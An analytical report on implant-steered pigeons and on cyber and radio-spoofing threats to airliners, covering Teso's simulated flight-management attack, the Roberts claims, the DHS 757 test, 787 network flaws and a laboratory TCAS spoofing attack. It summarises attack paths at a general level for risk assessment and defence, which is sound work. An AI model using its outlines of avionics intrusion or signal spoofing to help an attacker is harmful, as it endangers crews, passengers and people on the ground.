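The review *Progress of Micro-Stimulation Techniques to Alter Pigeons’ Motor Behavior* traces this work to a "robot bird" at Shandong University of Science and Technology in 2007. The university's later experiments were mostly indoors, and all those listed in the review used single birds.

Placing the wires is difficult because the target regions are tiny and close together. *Current Stimulation of the Midbrain Nucleus in Pigeons for Avian Flight Control* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in Seoul on 13 pigeons with implanted electrodes, in a room and a small aviary. Electrodes meant to cause a right turn did so in four of nine birds, and those meant to cause a left turn did so in eight of twelve.

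The 2023 study by Fang and colleagues took place outdoors in Nanjing, with 12 pigeons. At best, the birds turned in the intended direction 66% of the time. Depending on the stimulation, the average turn was about 15 to 55 degrees, with a radius of 25 to 135 m. The birds slowed down first and usually took around four seconds to change direction. At 15 m/s, a pigeon covers 60 m in that time. When the researchers tried stronger or longer stimulation, they often lost the bird.

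A success rate of 66% is low for a route with several turns. If each turn were independent, a pigeon would make five in a row only about 13% of the time (0.66⁵). An operator could repeat a failed command, but the bird would have changed position by then.

These were also trained homing pigeons flying back to their loft. Each candidate had flown the route alone at least 15 times before the experiment, and the researchers began stimulating the bird only after it had set off. They showed that they could push a pigeon off its path for a few seconds. Sending a pigeon somewhere it has no reason to go would be much harder, because its homing instinct would no longer guide it most of the way.

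Height seems easier to control than direction. In their 2025 study, Fang and colleagues made eight pigeons climb by an average of 12 m or descend by nearly 16 m, with success rates of 88% and 91%. One stronger setting made the birds drop 30 to 50 m in what looked like an uncontrolled fall. The birds also needed more stimulation to produce the same response as the days of testing went on, which could be a serious problem for a company that wants to use the same bird for months.

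The newest study helps explain why results vary so much. Tang and colleagues gave each of eight pigeons the same stimulation throughout its outdoor flights and found that the turn depended on how the bird was flying at the time. The turns varied about a third less when the bird's acceleration during the stimulation was above its own average. An operator might therefore get better results by waiting for such a moment, but following a route won't always leave time to wait. All three outdoor studies avoided winds above 2 m/s, so they provide little evidence about ordinary weather.

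There is some evidence that birds with implants can be steered along a whole route. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that compares a pigeon's satellite position with a planned path and stimulates the bird automatically when it strays. The review still rates animals with implants as less controllable than mechanical robots. Control is brief, and results vary between animals of the same species and even between trials with the same animal.

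### Neiry's claims

The Moscow company Neiry claims far more than this. In November 2025 it announced field tests with a flock of implanted pigeons. According to Meduza's *Russian neurotechnology company says it can steer pigeon flocks*, the company says any animal can be controlled remotely after the operation, without training, and that the bird "wants" to fly in the chosen direction. Nobody has shown what the bird wants, and a pigeon that turns to escape a touch simulated by the implant is hardly choosing its route.

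In late November 2026 Neiry began taking paid orders for aerial photography by pigeons, as a trial and only in Russia. Digitec's *Russian company offers aerial photography using remote-controlled pigeons* gives the price as at least 300,000 rubles, about €3,300, per square kilometre. The company reports more than 100 flights, over 1,000 photographs and one flight of more than ten hours. Mosregtoday's *В России разработали голубей-дронов с нейрочипами*, which relays an article in Forbes, says that operators have controlled birds from over 100 km away and that they upload a route as they would for a drone.

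Some of these figures don't match well. Neiry advertises up to 500 photographs per flight, but 1,000 photographs from 100 flights is an average of ten, so most flights were probably not full surveys. The company also gives a pigeon's daily range as up to 500 km, but a ten-hour flight would cover about 650 km at 18 m/s, the approximate speed of unstimulated pigeons in the Nanjing turning study. The bird on the record flight may have flown more slowly or rested on the way. Neither mismatch proves the company wrong, but an outside tester would want the flight logs.

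No such tester has come forward. Early in 2026, The Week's *Russia’s ‘cyborg’ spy pigeons* reported that there had been "no independent scientific verification". DroneXL distinguished between whether stimulation can influence a pigeon's flight, which researchers have shown, and whether Neiry can do it reliably as a service, for which there is little independent evidence. The paid trial has not changed this so far. Darik News' report on the launch, *Гълъби с чипове в мозъка вместо дронове*, relays experts' warnings that the system still has not been independently checked.

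The published studies support the claims about short turns and changes of height, and pigeons can certainly fly for hours. The claim that an untrained pigeon will follow any route an operator uploads is much harder to believe. A customer could test it by choosing a route away from the bird's loft on a day with ordinary wind, then comparing the bird's satellite track with the plan. The result would mean more if Neiry also published its failed flights.

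### Objections on behalf of the birds

The surgery puts the animals at risk, and Neiry has not published how many survive it. The company aims for a survival rate of 100% and says the implants don't shorten a pigeon's life, but Digitec notes that no long-term study is publicly available. Gizmodo reports that the company consults its own bioethicists and has not supplied any independent reviews.

Brandon Mak, who studies pigeons at the Technical University of Munich, warned that regularly flying 400 km could kill most pigeons. He also thinks technology should replace the use of live animals rather than add to it. Green Matters' *Russian Startup Tests Hacking Pigeon Brains to Develop First-Ever 'Bio-Drones'* (2026) quotes Nita Farahany, a bioethicist at Duke University, as saying that using implants to "puppeteer any species" feels "icky".

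University laboratories work under ethics approval, but their birds don't necessarily fare better. In Seoul, Jang and colleagues killed the pigeons soon after the tests and examined their brains to see where the electrodes were. The Nanjing groups also killed birds for this purpose. The researchers need that check to interpret their results, so improving the steering will probably require killing more birds. Possible uses in search and rescue could justify some of this, but an ordinary drone can already photograph buildings.

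### How much a bird can carry

Wildlife researchers commonly keep tracking tags below 3 to 5% of a bird's body mass. This rule of thumb is meant to protect the animal and isn't a physical limit on what it can lift. The packs in the pigeon studies were within this guideline. Fang and colleagues' 2023 pack weighed 14.9 g, or 3.5% of the body mass of their pigeons, which weighed about 430 g.

The pack itself uses up most of the allowance. If it weighs 15 g, this is what remains for a camera or another sensor:

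| Bird | Load at 3% | Load at 5% | Left at 5% after a 15 g pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon, 350 g | 10.5 g | 17.5 g | 2.5 g |
| Pigeon, 430 g | 12.9 g | 21.5 g | 6.5 g |
| Crow, 500 g | 15 g | 25 g | 10 g |
| Raven, 1.2 kg | 36 g | 60 g | 45 g |

With a 3% limit, both pigeons would be overloaded even without a camera. Smaller electronics reduce the load, and the stimulator in the 2025 height study weighed only 6.3 g, but Neiry's birds also carry solar cells. An operator who didn't care about the animal could exceed the convention, though a heavier load would tire the bird sooner and make it less likely to come back.

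Neiry's founder, Alexander Panov, has said that the company plans to use ravens for heavier loads. The table shows why. But surgeons use an atlas of the pigeon's brain to place the electrodes, so they would have to map the raven's brain in similar detail. The outdoor experiments also depended on birds that fly home to a loft, which ravens are not bred to do.

### Spying and attacking

A camera weighing a few grams is enough for some kinds of surveillance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm deploys brain-implanted pigeons as remote-controlled biodrones with cameras*, each pixel in Neiry's photographs covers about 20 cm on the ground. A person would be only two or three pixels across, so the picture might show that somebody was there but not who it was. A car would be about 20 pixels long. Neiry has announced a 48-megapixel camera to replace the current five-megapixel one. Over the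 same area, each pixel would then cover between 6 and 7 cm, which is still too coarse to recognise a face. A bird that flew lower would capture more detail but photograph less ground.

A pigeon also can't hover over a building or keep its camera on a moving person. Its main advantage is that people ignore it. Neiry advertises that its birds attract less attention than drones and don't need the usual flight permits, although Digitec points out that Russia's aviation authority is not among the bodies that the company says found no violations. The no-fly zones that manufacturers program into drones don't affect a pigeon, and equipment that detects drones by their shape or motors may classify it as an ordinary bird. No independent evidence shows that anyone has used Neiry's pigeons for military reconnaissance. The owner of a sensitive site can still take the simple precaution of keeping anything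 secret under a roof.

An attack force of such birds is much less plausible. The steering pack and a camera use up most or all of the weight a pigeon can carry, leaving little or no capacity for a weapon. Steering has a delay of around four seconds and the bird turns in a curve at least 25 m in radius, so nobody could guide one accurately to a particular person or window. An attacker would also need to operate on every bird and let it recover for about a week, whereas drones arrive ready to fly. Neiry describes its surgery as a production line but has not published how many birds it can produce.

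Pigeons' natural flocking could make birds with implants either easier or harder to coordinate. A bird in a flock responds to its neighbours as well as to its implant, and the published steering experiments released pigeons one at a time, so they don't show which influence would be stronger. Neiry's announcement of a flock doesn't show that the birds can divide up a task or take over from one another, as the drones in Swarmer's groups do.

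An AI agent would not remove these limits. If operators do upload routes as they would for a drone, an agent with access to the system could upload them too, and it might learn to time the stimulation better than a person. But the pigeon would still carry only a few grams and might turn the wrong way or go home. Ordinary drones would serve an attacker better, so a defender with a limited budget should prepare for those first.

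## Can an airliner be taken over through its computers?

An attack with a hijacked airliner needs only one aircraft, but the attacker would have to take control of it from outside through its computers. News reports often cite four cases from 2013 to 2019 as evidence that this is possible. The strength of each case depends on what equipment the researcher used and how far into the aircraft's systems he got.

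### Three networks on one aircraft

*Aviation Cybersecurity* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a typical airliner as having three groups of systems, which engineers call domains. Layouts vary widely between aircraft, but the general pattern is the same.

| Domain | What it contains | How it connects to the rest |
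|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | Flight controls, navigation, flight management, air traffic control functions | Separate from the other systems |
| Airline information services | Maintenance and fault monitoring, pilots' tablets, links to airport networks | Exchanges data with other domains and the ground, but cannot issue commands that directly control the aircraft |
| Passenger information and entertainment | Seat-back screens, cabin lighting, passengers' internet access | Receives flight data through a one-way channel |

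The moving map on a seat-back screen, for example, shows the aircraft's position and altitude, which the control domain sends out through the one-way channel. A passenger who hacked the screen could make it show the wrong altitude, but the pilots' instruments would stay correct because they don't get their readings from the map. To affect the flight, the passenger would have to find a path back into the control domain, get past whatever filters the traffic on it, and make a flight computer act on a message sent along it.

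Older aircraft have fewer such paths. Many use a wiring standard from 1977 that originally carried data one way and severely limited which commands systems could exchange. Newer aircraft may use a two-way standard from 2005, which helps maintenance crews find faults sooner but also gives designers more connections to protect. GAO warns that adding internet connections to old aircraft may raise the risk, because manufacturers built those aircraft without cybersecurity controls.

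### Backups, certificates and the crew

Aircraft designers assume that any computer may fail, so they provide backups for the important ones. If three independent computers each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on a flight, all three would fail together on one flight in a billion. This calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because if all three run the same software, a flaw that lets someone into one may let them into the others.

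According to Softpedia's *Security researcher Hugo Teso has analyzed the systems used by commercial aircraft* (2013), Teso, who is Spanish, said that developers had planned for the failure of a system and its backup, but had not considered that criminals might target the software. A backup of a different design gives better protection because the same flaw is less likely to affect both systems.

Certification also began with accidents in mind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires more rigorous testing for software whose faults could do more damage. Runway Girl Network's *Boeing, IFE experts hit back at hacker claims in FBI report* (2015) explains that entertainment systems usually need only level E, the least demanding, because a fault in them should not affect safety. The article puts radios at D and avionics at C, though the most critical software, such as flight controls,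 must meet level A.

The FAA adds special conditions, or requirements specific to one design, for aircraft with new kinds of network connections. The manufacturer assesses the risks, the FAA reviews the assessment, and the manufacturer tests the protections on a prototype. In 2020 GAO criticised the FAA for having no guidance on independent cybersecurity testing, and the FAA did not accept a recommendation to consider such tests for aircraft already in service. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) is more favourable, concluding that the certification process, together with a rule the FAA proposed in 2024, follows the main federal and industry practices for reducing these risks.

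If the technical protections fail, the crew can still fly by hand. Peter Lemme, an expert on aircraft communications, told Runway Girl Network that the pilot can override any failure of the system that manages thrust. An attacker who controlled only the autopilot or the flight management computer would therefore lose control of the aircraft soon after the pilots noticed. Disconnecting the autopilot would not stop an attacker who had reached the computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, but those computers are in the control domain and go through the strictest certification.

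### Teso's simulated aircraft

In April 2013 Teso presented his work at a security conference in Amsterdam. His abstract in *Aircraft Hacking* promised to show how to "take full control of an aircraft", but said he would attack virtual aircraft in a laboratory. His target was the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. He used second-hand units from eBay and simulation tools containing real aircraft code, according to Security Magazine's *Researcher Says Planes Can Be Hacked Remotely with Android App*. He compromised the system in simulation and ran the attack from a phone, so the press wrote about hijacking a plane with an app.

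Honeywell, which makes one of the systems, told reporters that Teso had hacked PC software for training pilots, not the certified software, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hijack an airplane with a phone*. The European regulator made the same objection. The FAA told SecurityWeek that it had seen his whole method (*FAA Dismisses ‘PlaneSploit’ Creator’s Claims*). It concluded that the method did not work on certified hardware, could not control the autopilot and could not stop a pilot from overriding it.

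Teso replied on his blog, and *Hugo Teso* (l33tdawg, 2013) reproduced the reply on the conference's news site. He said he had found the flaws in real on-board software and hardware, some of it only two or three years old. He agreed that his tools could not attack a real aircraft and said he had kept them that way on purpose. Sceptics had pointed out that the messages he sent include no command for changing the flight. Teso answered that he had used the messages only to deliver data that exploited flaws in the receiving computer, so the commands they officially allowed didn't matter.

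Both sides could be largely right, because the real code could contain the flaws and the attack could still fail on certified hardware that handles the code differently. On the evidence scale used for the other cases, this is a laboratory test of access to one computer. Even if the attack had worked in the air, the crew could have stopped following the computed route and steered by heading.

### What Chris Roberts told the FBI

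In April 2015 the security researcher Chris Roberts posted what Fortune (2015) calls a joke about hacking the United Airlines flight he was on. The FBI detained him and took his equipment. In its application for a search warrant, the FBI said Roberts had told agents that he broke into aircraft entertainment systems 15 to 20 times between 2011 and 2014. On one flight, according to the application, he altered the computer that manages thrust and ordered a climb, causing one engine to push the aircraft sideways.

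The Christian Science Monitor's *Did a hacker really make a plane go sideways* reports that the FBI also said agents had found signs of tampering with equipment in Roberts's row on a flight to Chicago. If so, somebody had interfered with an entertainment unit, which is far short of controlling an engine.

Boeing replied that entertainment systems receive position data and have communication links, but that the design isolates them from critical systems. Lemme told Runway Girl Network that some older connections carrying flight data to the entertainment system are less strictly separated than newer ones, but cannot change how the automatic flight controls operate. He called the claim about thrust "inconceivable".

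The industry consultant Michael Planey raised a simpler objection, that pilots would have noticed and reported an aircraft moving without a command, which would have led to an investigation. He also doubted that a passenger could tamper with the equipment more than a dozen times without anyone noticing. The public knows of the claims mainly through an FBI agent's account of what Roberts said. Roberts suggested that the account lacked context but did not explain further. By 2018, nobody had substantiated the claims or repeated them in a laboratory, according to AIN's *Boeing 757 Hacked in DHS Test* (2018).

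### The parked Boeing 757

To test a real aircraft, the US Department of Homeland Security bought an old Boeing 757 and gave researchers access to it at an airport in Atlantic City. Flight Safety Australia's *Government officials hack airliner* quotes Robert Hickey, the official in charge, as saying that the team acquired the aircraft on September 19, 2016, and that he hacked into it remotely two days later. The team used radio communications and equipment that could pass through airport security, and nobody touched the aircraft or helped from inside. The other details are classified.

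Hickey said the team had established "a presence on the systems of the aircraft". AIN points out that in cybersecurity, "presence" usually means the ability to stay on a system after getting in. An intruder with a presence might only be able to watch. AVweb's *DHS Hacked Airliner Systems* described this as "comprehensive access", a much stronger claim than anything in Hickey's quoted words.

Boeing observed the test and said it "did not identify any cyber vulnerabilities" in the 757 or any other Boeing aircraft. This seems to contradict Hickey, but AIN suggests that the team may have used ordinary features of the radio equipment rather than a fault. Older aircraft accept some messages without checking who sent them. A manufacturer might not call that a vulnerability because the equipment is working as designed, but an airline would still want to know about it.

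CBS News' *Experts working with Homeland Security hacked into Boeing 757* reports that the department described the test conditions as an "artificial environment" with "risk reduction measures" already in place. It did not explain the measures, so an outsider can't tell whether they made the test easier or harder than an attack on an airliner in service. An official briefed on the test told CBS that it required a very specific approach on an old aircraft and had not made him or her afraid to fly.

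Documents released later make the result look more serious. *Exploding Cargo. Hacked GPS Devices. Spoofed Coordinates* (Wise, 2025) quotes one that says early testing had found viable attack methods that "could impact flight operations". *Hacks on a Plane* (Kelleher, 2018) describes a 2016 presentation that says most commercial aircraft in use had few or no cyber protections. Neither document says that the team controlled the 757, and interfering with its communications would also affect flight operations.

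AIN offered reassurance mainly because it thought few attackers could match the team's expertise. The team's members came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the US Air Force, a national laboratory and specialist companies. AIN accepted that some governments could match them, but said observers did not believe those governments wanted to attack airliners. Both parts of this argument have weakened since 2018. AI agents can now do some of the work of a skilled intruder, and Wise describes incendiary parcels at European freight depots in 2024 that investigators suspect Russian military intelligence sent.

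### The Boeing 787's software

In September 2018, Ruben Santamarta, who worked for the security company IOActive, found software for the networks of the Boeing 787 and 737 on a Boeing server that anybody could reach. He analysed a Honeywell component that helps keep the 787's networks apart, but he had no aircraft to run the software on. In August 2019 he announced that the component contained flaws an attacker could use to get from the less trusted networks to the one that carries avionics data.

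Dark Reading's *Boeing 787 On-Board Network Vulnerable to Remote Hacking, Researcher Says* (2019) reports that Santamarta did all of this in a laboratory and made that clear. An intruder who reached the avionics network might try to replace the software on a flight computer, but Santamarta did not know whether the computer would check the new software and reject it. "We don't have a 787", he said. The article confuses the crew information system with the avionics network, although crew systems generally belong to the airline's domain.

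Boeing said it had tried the attacks in laboratories and on an aircraft, and that other defences in the 787's network had stopped them. According to Packt Hub, which relayed a report in Wired, the company put a 787 into "flight mode" and had its own engineers attempt the attack. The FAA said it was satisfied with Boeing's assessment.

According to the closing slides of the talk *Arm IDA and Cross Check* (Santamarta, 2019), Boeing and Honeywell confirmed that the flawed code existed, but Boeing said that protections added when the software was built prevented anyone from exploiting the flaws. IOActive could not find those protections in its copy of the software. It asked which version Boeing had tested and offered to help reproduce the attack, but Boeing declined the help and did not name the version.

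IOActive told Dark Reading that it had been meeting Boeing and Honeywell every week. Santamarta later wrote on his blog, Reversemode (2022), that there had been no technical discussions after he signed a confidentiality agreement. Both accounts can be true if the weekly meetings were not technical. In *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, Schneier (2019) sided with Santamarta and wrote that he would bet money that Boeing was wrong, but he did not claim to have tested anything.

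Santamarta published his method but had no aircraft to test it on, and Boeing, which did have aircraft, kept its method private. He ended his slides by asking a capable third party to check whether the protections work. A test on a real 787 could settle most of the dispute if both sides agreed on the software version and procedure beforehand. Until then, it is reasonable to believe that the flaws existed and to leave open whether they mattered in flight.

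### A checklist for a remote hijacking

To hijack an airliner remotely, an attacker would have to get past all of these barriers on the same aircraft while it was flying.

| Barrier | Teso, 2013 | Roberts, 2015 | Boeing 757, 2016 | Boeing 787, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an aircraft system from outside | In simulation | No, he was a passenger | Yes, on a parked aircraft | Not tried on an aircraft |
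| Get into the control domain | In simulation | Unconfirmed claim | Classified | Claim from software analysis; Boeing disputes it |
| Make certified avionics obey | FAA says no | Unconfirmed claim | Classified | Unknown |
| Get past backups and independent instruments | Not shown | Not shown | Classified | Not tested |
| Keep the crew from noticing and overriding | FAA says no | Not shown | Not a test of a flying crew | Not tested |

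No public case meets the checklist. In July 2026 GAO wrote that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, as it had in 2020. Because airliners make tens of thousands of flights a day, the lack of reports is modest evidence that such attacks are difficult. The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how many attackers had tried. GAO's 2026 report also mentions vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited "in avionics and ground systems". The list that follows describes general weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, but no attack on a flight computer.

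These barriers are not independent, because someone who can get into the control domain of a real aircraft probably knows that model unusually well, which would also help them attack the avionics. The results in the classified cells could be successes or failures.

An attacker who wanted to cause a crash, and didn't care where, would not need control for long. The crew would also be less able to override the attacker near the ground, because they would have less time to work out what was wrong. An attacker can send false navigation or collision signals without breaking into the aircraft's computers, but the crew stays in command.

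AI would probably help an attacker most with work like Santamarta's, which needs a copy of the software and a lot of patience. The models in Booz Allen's tests are getting better at finding flaws without source code, but an agent would still need certified hardware to tell whether a flaw has any effect. The estimate for airliners should rise substantially if an agent that started on the airline's network got into the control domain of a complete avionics laboratory, with the manufacturer's protections working and pilots at the controls.

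### What more automation would change

Several of these barriers depend on having pilots on board. Some small aircraft already have an emergency system that can choose an airport and land if the pilot collapses. Airline crews also use automatic landing in fog, but they set up the approach and watch it throughout. An emergency system has to work when nobody on board can fly, so it needs control of the whole flight.

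The system's security depends on who can start it and who can cancel it. If only a button in the cabin or a sensor on board can start it, a hacker on the ground has no direct way to trigger it. If a controller or an airline could start it remotely, the aircraft would need a channel for receiving commands, which the designers would have to protect as carefully as the flight controls. A system that the cockpit could not cancel might stop a hijacker who had got past the cockpit door, but it would also leave the crew unable to stop someone hijacking the aircraft from the ground.

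Remotely piloted cargo aircraft need a constant command link, which would give an attacker a channel that today's airliners lack. *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025) gives three reasons why drones are more vulnerable than crewed aircraft: nobody is on board to intervene, they rely heavily on wireless links, and many commercial models have poorly protected electronics. Certification could deal with the electronics of a large cargo aircraft, but the aircraft would still depend on its link and have no pilot on board. Crewed aircraft are less protected than the survey suggests. It credits them with protected air traffic control channels, but GAO notes that some of the messages they receive are unauthenticated.

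*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) covers a related group of aircraft, electric ones that take off vertically and may fly with a remote pilot or none. It lists threats to the command link such as jamming, false commands and compromised gateways. It proposes defences including two separate radio paths, encryption that also verifies the sender, and a plan for safely reducing the aircraft's functions if the link gets worse. In remote piloting, the limit on delay can be as low as 10 milliseconds for critical manoeuvres, so an attacker might cause trouble just by slowing the link. The survey covers expected threats as well as known ones and does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

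A cargo aircraft with no one on board puts fewer lives at risk in the air, but it could still hit people on the ground. Like a drone, it therefore needs a safe procedure to follow if it loses its control link.

Flying airliners with one pilot instead of two would be a smaller change. The pilot could still disconnect the automation, but would have no colleague to question a plausible false reading. The aircraft would also need a backup in case the pilot became ill, such as automatic landing or help from the ground. Advice from the ground would leave the pilot in control, but if someone there could fly the aircraft, it would have the same exposed link as a remotely piloted one.

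Airlines are connecting more of their software to networks. Pilots' tablets used to have no connection to the control domain in flight, but GAO reported in 2020 that suppliers were developing some that could send instructions directly to the flight management system. This would save pilots from typing in a route, but it would also give malware on the tablet a path towards the flight computers. In 2018 Ken Munro of the security company Pen Test Partners used an unsecured tablet on a disused Boeing 747 to show potential weaknesses, according to Wise.

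Loading software over a network also gives airliners some of the shared weaknesses of a drone fleet, because one airline server may supply many aircraft. Santamarta found two such servers exposed on the public internet. Network loading lets airlines install security fixes sooner, but it does little to shorten the approval process. Industry officials told GAO that changing one line of safety-critical flight software can take a year and cost about $1 million, mostly for testing and review.

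Signed updates, installed on a few aircraft first, would protect an airline's fleet much as they protect a fleet of drones. An aircraft can also require an engineer on the ground to approve each installation.

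## Misleading an aircraft with false signals

Signed updates protect an aircraft's software but not the radio signals it receives in flight. A false signal leaves the crew in command, so it does harm only if they or the autopilot act on it, or if it distracts them.

### Why the signals carry no proof of origin

A receiver can authenticate a message if the sender attaches a code that nobody else could have produced. Older aviation signals have no such code. Their design, like early aircraft certification, dealt with accidents rather than attacks, as Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) point out in *A View from the Cockpit*. Programmable radios have since made it much cheaper to imitate an aircraft or a ground station.

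Authentication is difficult to add now because each aircraft has to communicate with thousands of others, some of them decades old. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues explain in *On a Collision Course* (2024) that the standard for TCAS, the collision warning system, requires equipment to accept any correctly addressed message. If new units ignored messages without an authentication code, they might fail to warn of a collision with an older aircraft, but if they accepted such messages, an attacker could pose as an older aircraft.

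The evidence of trouble differs from one signal to another.

| Signal | What it tells the crew | In service | Only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Their position and the time | Jamming and spoofing affect many flights | Full control of a drone's movements |
| ADS-B | The identity and position of other aircraft | Spoofed aircraft broadcast wrong positions | Broadcasts from aircraft that don't exist |
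| TCAS | Which aircraft are close, and whether to climb or descend | False alerts near Washington DC | False aircraft, and instructions switched off |
| Text messages | Clearances, flight plans and other updates | Interference can cut the connection | Forged messages to a simulated aircraft |

### Satellite interference in numbers

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, publishes two measures of interference, one of which counts reported incidents. Reports of jamming were 67% higher in 2025 than in 2023, and reports of spoofing were 193% higher (IATA, 2026).

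The other measure comes from data that aircraft record automatically. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The recorded rate rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025, and nearly all of that increase came in 2024.

The two measures may differ because crews have become more willing to report interference. The automatic data could also miss much of the growth in spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a way to measure spoofing from these data.

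European figures also depend on who reports what. RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an article in Aviation Week, says the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. The article suggests that the true number is 50 times that, about 300,000. RNTF is a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, so it has a reason to choose striking numbers.

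Counts for single days vary widely. OBOZ.UA, a Ukrainian site citing The Telegraph, puts the number of spoofed flights on August 1 at 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Comparing only 2024 with 2025 would suggest that the problem was shrinking.

According to IATA's assessment, armed forces are the main source of deliberate, severe interference with civil aviation. They are often trying to confuse enemy drones, but nearby airliners pick up the same signals. Inside GNSS reports that in October 2025 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, condemned interference from Russia and North Korea.

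### What interference does to a flight

A bad satellite signal can affect several cockpit systems. IATA says the possible effects include losing satellite-guided approaches, the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) and text messages from controllers, which rely on GPS time. The terrain warning system may also issue a false "pull up" alert or fail to warn the crew of real danger. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases where a receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover. An aircraft could therefore leave the affected area and still have no satellite navigation when it reached its destination.

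EASA warns that these effects can add up and that the extra work can confuse crews and controllers. In the United States, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026) says that attacks including spoofing and jamming have delayed flights and put safety at risk at airports.

Crews usually cope with GPS interference, as they did over the Netherlands on November 9, 2026. IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports that GPS failed on around 50 aircraft for about 20 minutes, while UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) cites an analyst who counted about 80. The interference disrupted the satellite-guided approaches of seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, but all seven landed safely with help from controllers. The Dutch air traffic service considers jamming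 the likely cause.

### Wrong positions and forged messages

An aircraft that accepts a false satellite position broadcasts it over ADS-B. In one case reported by OBOZ.UA, spoofing made an aircraft over Poland appear to be in Lima, Peru. If ADS-B messages carried signatures, controllers could reject broadcasts from aircraft that don't exist, but signatures wouldn't have prevented this error, because the real aircraft would have signed the false position.

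Controllers can catch both kinds of error by checking ADS-B against an independent source, such as radar. They can also compare when the same broadcast arrives at several ground stations, which shows where the transmitter is. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend this comparison, along with software that rejects tracks no aircraft could fly.

There is less evidence about forged text messages. Hugo Teso used them in his 2013 attack, but only against a simulated aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues list forged messages as a threat and add that an attacker could use AI to clone a controller's voice. They suggest signing instructions and waiting to act on any instruction whose voice and text versions disagree. A crew that receives an odd clearance by text can already ask the controller to confirm it by radio, but a cloned voice would make that check less reliable.

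### False aircraft on a real TCAS unit

TCAS is harder to deceive than ADS-B because it measures distance itself. It queries a nearby aircraft, times the reply and uses the speed of light to calculate the distance. A timing error of one microsecond changes the result by 150 m, so a forged reply has to arrive at almost exactly the right moment. Earlier researchers had not managed this against real equipment.

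In 2024, using certified TCAS equipment in a laboratory, Longo and colleagues made nonexistent aircraft appear on the display, approach, and trigger instructions to climb or descend. By their calculation, an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 km away. An airliner at cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which they think would usually be long enough for the attack. They also found a way to stop the equipment from issuing any instructions.

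The attack was easier in the laboratory than it would be in real airspace. No other equipment was using the frequency, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals among many. The attacker would also need to know precisely where the target was and how it was moving. The researchers kept their signals inside the building and did not release the code for the attack.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded in January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*. It says that an airline can fully fix the flaw that disables instructions by moving to ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, or by upgrading the aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers queries. Longo and colleagues expected ACAS X to arrive only in the 2030s, so upgrading the transponder is probably more practical for now. CISA lists no remedy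 for the flaw that creates false aircraft. It considers both flaws unlikely to matter outside a laboratory and knew of no attacks that used them.

OPSGROUP, which covers flight operations, discussed the advisory alongside false TCAS alerts near Washington DC. It found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw that disables instructions. The alerts show that TCAS can give false warnings in service, but they are not evidence of an attack.

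Longo and colleagues propose two checks that airlines could add one aircraft at a time. The first measures the vertical angle from which a reply arrives, so that a transmitter on the ground could not easily pass for an aircraft overhead. The second uses the change in frequency caused by motion to estimate how fast the other aircraft is actually approaching. The manufacturers that replied to the researchers saw no need to act themselves, since the weakness affects any equipment that follows the standard. They are right about the fault, but their position leaves airlines waiting for the standard to change.

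### Thirty pilots in a simulator

Whether a false warning is dangerous depends on how the crew respond. Smith and colleagues had 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each make three simulator flights, with a different false signal on each flight. In one, the terrain warning sounded shortly before landing. In another, TCAS reported a series of aircraft that weren't there. In the third, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway led them toward a point too far along it.

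| False signal | What the pilots did | Felt less safe | Lost some trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain warning | 20 abandoned the first landing; 12 eventually switched the warning off | 14 | 29 |
| Aircraft on TCAS | 26 turned off its instructions, including 11 who switched TCAS off completely | 28 | 29 |
| Landing guidance | 26 abandoned the first landing; all landed by their third attempt | 19 | 23 |

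TCAS caused the most trouble. Pilots must obey its instructions within seconds, and some participants said they normally get one a year at most. On average, participants received more than four before they turned the instructions off. By then most of them suspected that the aircraft TCAS was reporting were false, but they had no checklist for the situation. Three thought it too risky to turn the instructions off and kept obeying them, which would have meant one steep climb or descent after another.

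Switching off a system that keeps giving false alarms is a reasonable decision, and the pilots said it let them concentrate on flying. But it also removes the system's protection against a real collision later in the flight, so an attacker could make a flight less safe even after the crew had stopped believing the false signal.

The false landing guidance was easier to deal with once the pilots understood the problem, because they could use another kind of approach. But understanding it took time, and those who abandoned the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, just over a minute before touchdown. The weather was good enough for many of them to notice that they were too high. In fog they would have had less to check the guidance against.

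In the study's results, two pilots returned to their departure airport during the TCAS flight, but its discussion of costs gives the number of diversions as four. The UK's aviation regulator puts the cost of a diversion at £10,000 to £80,000. An abandoned landing costs much less. The study's figures imply about $216 in fuel for a Boeing 737, including the second approach, and about $721 for a Boeing 777. These amounts use January 2019 prices and exclude the cost of the delay.

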